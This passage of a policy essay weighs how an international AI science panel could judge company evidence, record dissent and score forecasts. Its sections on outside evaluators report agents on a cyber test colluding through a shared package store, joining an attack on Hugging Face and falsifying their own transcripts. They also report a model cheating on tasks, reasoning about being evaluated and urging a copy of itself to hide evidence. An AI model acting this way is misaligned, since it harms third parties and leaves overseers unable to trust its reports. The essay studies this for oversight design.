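Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, nominated advisers for the second edition. The advisers could comment, but the writers had full discretion over the content. As with the ozone science panel, governments can point out errors and gaps but cannot veto a finding.

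The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for two separate assessments. A broad UN process would address the concerns of many countries over several years, and a group of independent scientists, which could work faster and in more technical depth, would report annually on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the findings on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN panel is close to the kind of process Carnegie warned about, since scientists control the text and governments do not approve it. It also reports every year, which leaves less time for broad consultation than Carnegie had in mind.

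Bengio's role in both assessments has some advantages. The UN panel's members had to produce a large international report in a few months, and most of them had never worked together, but Bengio had already led one. He can also help the two groups avoid duplicating work or using the same terms in different ways. He does not control the UN panel, whose 40 members elected him and Ressa.

The main disadvantage is that agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 safety report repeatedly, and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. It relies on that report for its claims that outsiders cannot properly verify companies' safety tests and that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because they may act too late if they wait for proof. A reader who finds these claims in both reports might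 think two groups had reached them separately.

The overlap also makes it easier to dismiss both reports at once. Bengio told reporters in July that he takes part in public debates about AI policy, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. A government that distrusts his views has a reason to distrust both assessments, even if his views are correct. Separate chairs would remove that reason, but the evidence would still not be independent if both groups kept using the same studies and company documents.

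### Plans for 2027

The UN panel plans briefs on subjects such as AI and the environment, child safety, and whether existing AI rules work. In June, the EU had suggested briefs on the environment and children. The panel has also said it is ready to take on new tasks from governments. Requests like these can make its work more useful, but they also give governments some influence over what it studies.

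Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, so the report may have more direct influence than the earlier one.

Governments will then review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel's creation, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. During the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, they may decide whether the panel should continue, even though its members' terms run until early 2029. They could therefore decide after seeing only one comprehensive report. Its authors will know this as they write, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that powerful governments would resent. The whaling commission's scientists softened their advice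 under similar pressure in 1954.

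## Designing an AI panel whose findings can be trusted

Governments left most of the UN panel's procedure open, so before their 2027 report its members can still decide how to weigh company evidence, record disagreements and correct mistakes. Treaty bodies have tried methods for all these tasks, but some are harder to use on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies hold the most important data, and most advanced models come from companies in just two countries, the United States and China, according to UN News' *AI explained*. The models also change within months. Some of the best evidence is a trade secret, or would be dangerous to publish because it explains how to misuse a model.

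| Task | What carries over from treaty bodies | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Open selection, published interests, secure funding | Many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies |
| Getting data | Checks that do not rely on the party reporting | Outsiders need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models |
| Settling disputes | Results under several assumptions, and rules agreed in advance | There are few years of data for testing a rule, and a model may behave differently during a test |
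| Agreeing the text | Scientists control the wording and record dissent | A long approval process can leave the text out of date |
| Checking old findings | Dated forecasts with numbers | Results arrive within months, so checking is quicker |
| Correcting mistakes | A second team repeats the calculation | A correction that takes four months may come after the next model |

Because AI develops quickly, an AI panel could check many of its forecasts before its members' three-year terms end. The ozone panel will have to wait until about 2066 to check its best-known forecast.

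### Choosing and funding the members

Like the Seabed Authority, an AI panel would lose much of its expertise if it excluded everyone with ties to the industry. It could instead publish members' interests and keep them from drafting passages about a company that pays them.

National climate councils offer some evidence on how to protect a panel's independence. *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026) recommends open calls for members, independent selection panels and multi-year budgets, all guaranteed by law because a government can easily drop an informal arrangement. Ireland's council shows the risk of reserving seats for particular interests. Critics said its ex officio members, who included a representative of the farming sector, made it harder for the council to recommend deeper emissions cuts where those interests were strong.

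Averchenkova says effective climate councils cannot take private money. If the UN panel adopted that rule, it would need more public money to replace its private donations.

Greenpeace International commissioned Averchenkova's paper, which mainly assesses councils by their influence on policy. A council can influence policy and still get its facts wrong, so these protections are only part of what an AI panel needs.

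### What outside evaluators have found

The UN panel cannot demand data from companies, so it depends on what others find. UN News reports that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves.

Outside reviewers do not always accept a developer's conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the argument with the help of some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. That does not mean the risk was high, but a panel that repeated Anthropic's conclusion without mentioning the review would have made it look better supported than it was.

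METR investigated a much more serious case that summer. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, those agents discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

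About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI's offices. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps, so OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. They spent six days there in total and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

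They also found that some agents had worked out how to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Investigators therefore need a second record to compare with the transcript, such as a log from the computer the agent attacked, just as tuna scientists compared logbooks with market sales.

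OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It chose the dates that METR could examine and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation, and its planned remedies. It could also remove unpublished information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A fisheries observer who could board only at the captain's invitation would have a similar reason to avoid offending the captain.

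The incident was too large for the team to read every transcript closely, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small part of the communication was also missing from the data.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the company's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

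### Who controls access and publication

The terms for outside evaluators changed considerably in the second half of 2026. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on unpublished information.

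In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company. They would have "ongoing, employee-like access" to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

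The companies' first arrangements differ considerably. The table's details of METR's work at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

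| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsiders | Anthropic | OpenAI | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| People inside the company | Six | Six, for four months | None |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | Published research and what companies volunteer |
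| What they can publish | Their findings without a company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Reports on their work, with an explanation of its conditions and limits | Their own report |

Anthropic gives some evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

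OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three organisations besides Apollo Research. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

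These limits could hide problems that employees know about but nobody has written up. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the organisations OpenAI chose and that it acted voluntarily, but agrees that the evaluators' access is not "employee-level".

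Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for a public authority and can use legal powers to get records, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators and set the terms. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators into law. This would make it harder for a company to withdraw access. To make evaluators more independent, the law would also have to give someone other than the company a say in choosing them.

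The UN panel could use this work without placing its own members in every company. It could ask evaluators for their reports, along with a list of what they could not see and what the company removed. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of access limits and redactions. The panel could also label the evidence behind each finding as a company's own account, a review that the company had to approve, a review that did not need its approval, or a test that anyone can repeat.

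Evidence that would be dangerous to publish needs separate treatment. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute can examine it and publish only their conclusions. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested, without having to explain how to repeat the attacks. A small group of panel members with security clearance could review such results. Outsiders would be unable to check the group's work, just as they could not check the estimates in the southern bluefin tuna commission's confidential market report. To compensate, a second cleared team could repeat the most important calculations.

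### Publishing a measurement under rival assumptions

Even with good access, evaluators can disagree about what a test result means. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon". It finds out how long each software task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, though it may finish them much faster.

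GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because METR detected the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
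| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts five long tasks. It solves one properly, fails one and cheats on three. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 20 per cent. If they leave out the three attempts that involved cheating, it has solved one task of two, or 50 per cent. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 80 per cent. The same five attempts can therefore put the model below, at or above the 50 per cent mark, depending on how the evaluators treat cheating.

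The effect is greatest for long tasks because METR has few of them. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The Decoder notes that only five are designed to take 16 hours or more. If evaluators remove two or three results from such a small group, they lose much of the evidence about what the model can do.

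The three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated measure slightly different things. Counting cheating as failure is sensible if users want to know how much work they can trust the model to do as instructed. But it may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at exploiting the test. Skill at exploiting tests matters for cybersecurity, but it does not show that the model can complete a long software project. Leaving out the attempts may make the remaining tasks unusually easy, because a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

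METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based that judgement partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. A panel reporting this would need to mention that other evidence, or readers might think METR's own measurement had established the conclusion.

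The panel could publish all three figures and say which of its conclusions depend on the method used. Suppose governments want to know whether any model can complete software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. Under METR's usual method, the answer is probably no, although 40 hours is at the very top of the range. The other two methods give central estimates well above 40 hours. The southern bluefin scientists did something similar when they tested several histories of the missing catch instead of assuming one was right.

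If a future model shows much less bad behaviour in tests, METR says, it may have learned to avoid detection. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A panel should therefore report how hard evaluators looked and what they could see, as well as how many problems they found.

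### Registering forecasts and scoring them

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI experts, "superforecasters" with strong prediction records, and members of the public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. This is stricter than the 50 per cent horizon because a model must succeed on four tasks out of five.

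The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This exceeded the public's median and came close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

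The experts had expected an increase of 1.9 hours by the end of the year. An increase of 1.6 hours, about 84 per cent of that, came within 18 days. But a sudden jump in a published record can reflect when a test was run more than how fast progress is, and one result is not enough to show that experts are usually too cautious. The forecast's final error also depends on the best result by 31 December.

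The forecast can still be compared with the growth rate the experts seem to have expected. The formula is:

forecast = starting value × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

The UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months in its preliminary report. There are about 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of the year. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows over that period from 1.5 hours to 1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7), or about 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median forecast. If it doubles every four months, it grows to about 6.4 hours. The comparison is rough because time horizons at different levels of reliability may grow at different rates.

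An AI panel could keep a public register of such forecasts. Each entry would give a central estimate, a range, a deadline, and the test and version used to score the forecast. The version matters because METR changes its tasks, and the same model could score higher or lower on a new set. The panel would also stop accepting forecasts before new results came out. The 2026 survey stayed open for three days after METR published the Mythos result, so some respondents may have known the result when they answered.

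The panel could measure its bias with Mohn's rho, which fishery scientists use to compare old estimates with the latest ones. Here, it would compare the panel's forecasts with the outcomes. Suppose the panel forecasts that the longest 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 will be 3.4 hours, and it turns out to be 5 hours. That forecast would be 32 per cent too low. If the panel's other two forecasts were 20 per cent too low and 10 per cent too high, its bias would be the average of the three errors, −14 per cent. The panel should also publish the average size of its errors, about 21 per cent in this example, because high and low forecasts partly cancel out in the bias.

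A forecast that gives a probability needs a different score, such as the commonly used Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the panel gives an event a 70 per cent chance, it scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The panel would need to make many forecasts before its average score was a reliable measure of its accuracy.

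The panel could improve its score by choosing easy questions. An outside group could reduce this problem by choosing some of the questions. These could include questions about harm, such as how many serious incidents companies will report, because a panel might predict software test scores well but predict danger poorly.

Badly framed questions are another problem. After the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its survey, an outside blogger found an error involving a question that required people to predict how others would judge the outcome, and the institute revised its report. Such questions are sometimes useful, but they measure expectations about other people's opinions as well as about AI. For example, participants in the 2026 survey predicted when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts' median answer was 2050. An AI panel would learn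 faster from forecasts that can be checked by measurement within a year or two.

### Membership, speed, dissent and triggers

Published proposals differ considerably on what an international panel should do. In 2024, a UN advisory body on AI recommended annual reports, quarterly digests on particular themes and special reports on emerging risks. The same year, the Carnegie Endowment proposed two assessments, one broad and one technical. More recent proposals from METR and Amodei mainly concern companies and national law, but they would give either kind of panel better evidence.

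A broad membership helps governments trust that a panel has considered their concerns, while a small group of specialists can examine a new result more quickly. The UN panel could let a few members with relevant expertise write short, clearly preliminary notes, and ask all 40 members to review the evidence for the annual report. The panel would need to rotate the members of the smaller group, because experts from rich countries and large companies could otherwise dominate it.

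METR took about six weeks from the end of the Hugging Face attack to publish its investigation, even with people on site. The panel could probably summarise a report like that in one of its planned briefs within a few weeks, but an annual report might come too late to affect a company's next model. Briefs written quickly will contain more mistakes, so another team should repeat any important calculation before publication, as the mixed-fisheries group did with the cod forecast. The panel should also publish corrections as prominently as the original brief.

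Recorded dissent would also save time, because members could publish a finding without agreeing on every word. If 35 members thought a company had shown that a model was safe enough to release and five did not, readers would learn more from both views than from a vague compromise. Governments could quote only the five, as they sometimes did with dissenting whale scientists. The panel could limit this by asking each side to give its evidence and register a forecast that would help show who was right. Some disagreements are about values, though, and forecasts cannot settle those.

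The panel could agree in advance on a trigger that would require it to act. For example, it could promise a special brief within 30 days if two separate teams found that a model could complete 40-hour tasks half the time. It would have to decide how to count cheating before seeing the results, because afterwards everyone would know which method gave the answer they wanted. With METR's June figures, the model would be below the trigger if cheating counted as failure, but above it if evaluators left those attempts out.

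The trigger could also use the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. METR's usual method gave an upper end of 40 hours, so the model would just reach the trigger. Poor data would then lead to more caution, as under the whaling commission's catch rule. A model with poor data would come under review sooner, and its developer would have a reason to help produce better tests, but there would also be more false alarms.

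Scientists tested the tuna and whaling rules on simulated populations, but no comparably reliable simulation of AI development exists. Researchers could test a trigger on past AI results, although a few years of data would provide only a weak test. A company might also train a model to do well or badly on a known test. The panel could make this harder by combining several kinds of evidence, as the Cape Town Procedure does for tuna, and by keeping some test questions secret.

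The UN panel cannot prescribe policy, so its trigger could start an investigation or a brief but not stop a release. Governments could separately agree to reply to each brief and explain any decision not to act. Averchenkova finds that climate councils have more influence where the law requires the government to respond, as in Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Germany's council does rigorous work but has less influence, which she attributes to the lack of such a duty. Politics may explain part of the difference, because governments that care more about climate change may also be more willing to pass such laws.

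### Objections to an international AI panel

The most serious objection is that no design can succeed without the leading AI states. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, and its companies develop many of the most capable models. If the US government told those companies not to cooperate, the panel could not inspect their unreleased models or make the companies change anything. Atlantic bluefin tuna recovered only after the countries with the largest fleets accepted lower catch limits, which they had not done in response to better reports alone.

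Supporters can reply that a panel may still learn a great deal without a government's help. Scientists in South Korea and Japan measured CFC-11 from eastern China without needing China's permission. Researchers anywhere can likewise test a public AI model. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack involved one such model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. To learn about those models, the panel would depend on companies granting access or on incidents that cause visible harm outside the company.

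A government can also reject an international body but support some of the same checks at home. OpenAI says its embedded evaluations support commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Amodei notes that the White House has also taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. American courts may bring out more evidence. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but lawyers can often obtain documents that a UN panel cannot demand.

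None of this replaces American participation. Without the United States, a panel could still compare evidence, show where companies' claims lack support and help other governments decide which systems to buy or allow. But it would be much less likely to get all the leading developers to accept the same limits, since a country that accepted them alone might fear falling behind.

Companies and governments may also object that international access would expose trade secrets or help a rival. Sharing model architecture, or methods that could help an attacker, does carry that risk. But the panel can judge whether two evaluation teams got the same result without having copies of the models. The raw data could stay inside the company, and the panel could receive the teams' conclusions, how uncertain they are, and a list of what was redacted. The panel would then have to trust the evaluators, so it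 matters a great deal how they are chosen and whether they are free to publish.

Voluntary access may not last once an evaluator reports a finding that would cost the company money. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, but it can still choose whom to admit to its next evaluation. Amodei's proposed law would help if governments adopted it and gave an authority outside the companies some say in choosing evaluators. Until then, the panel could publish each company's access terms every year and record any that became more restrictive. A company could still shut evaluators out, but governments would know this when they read its next safety claim.
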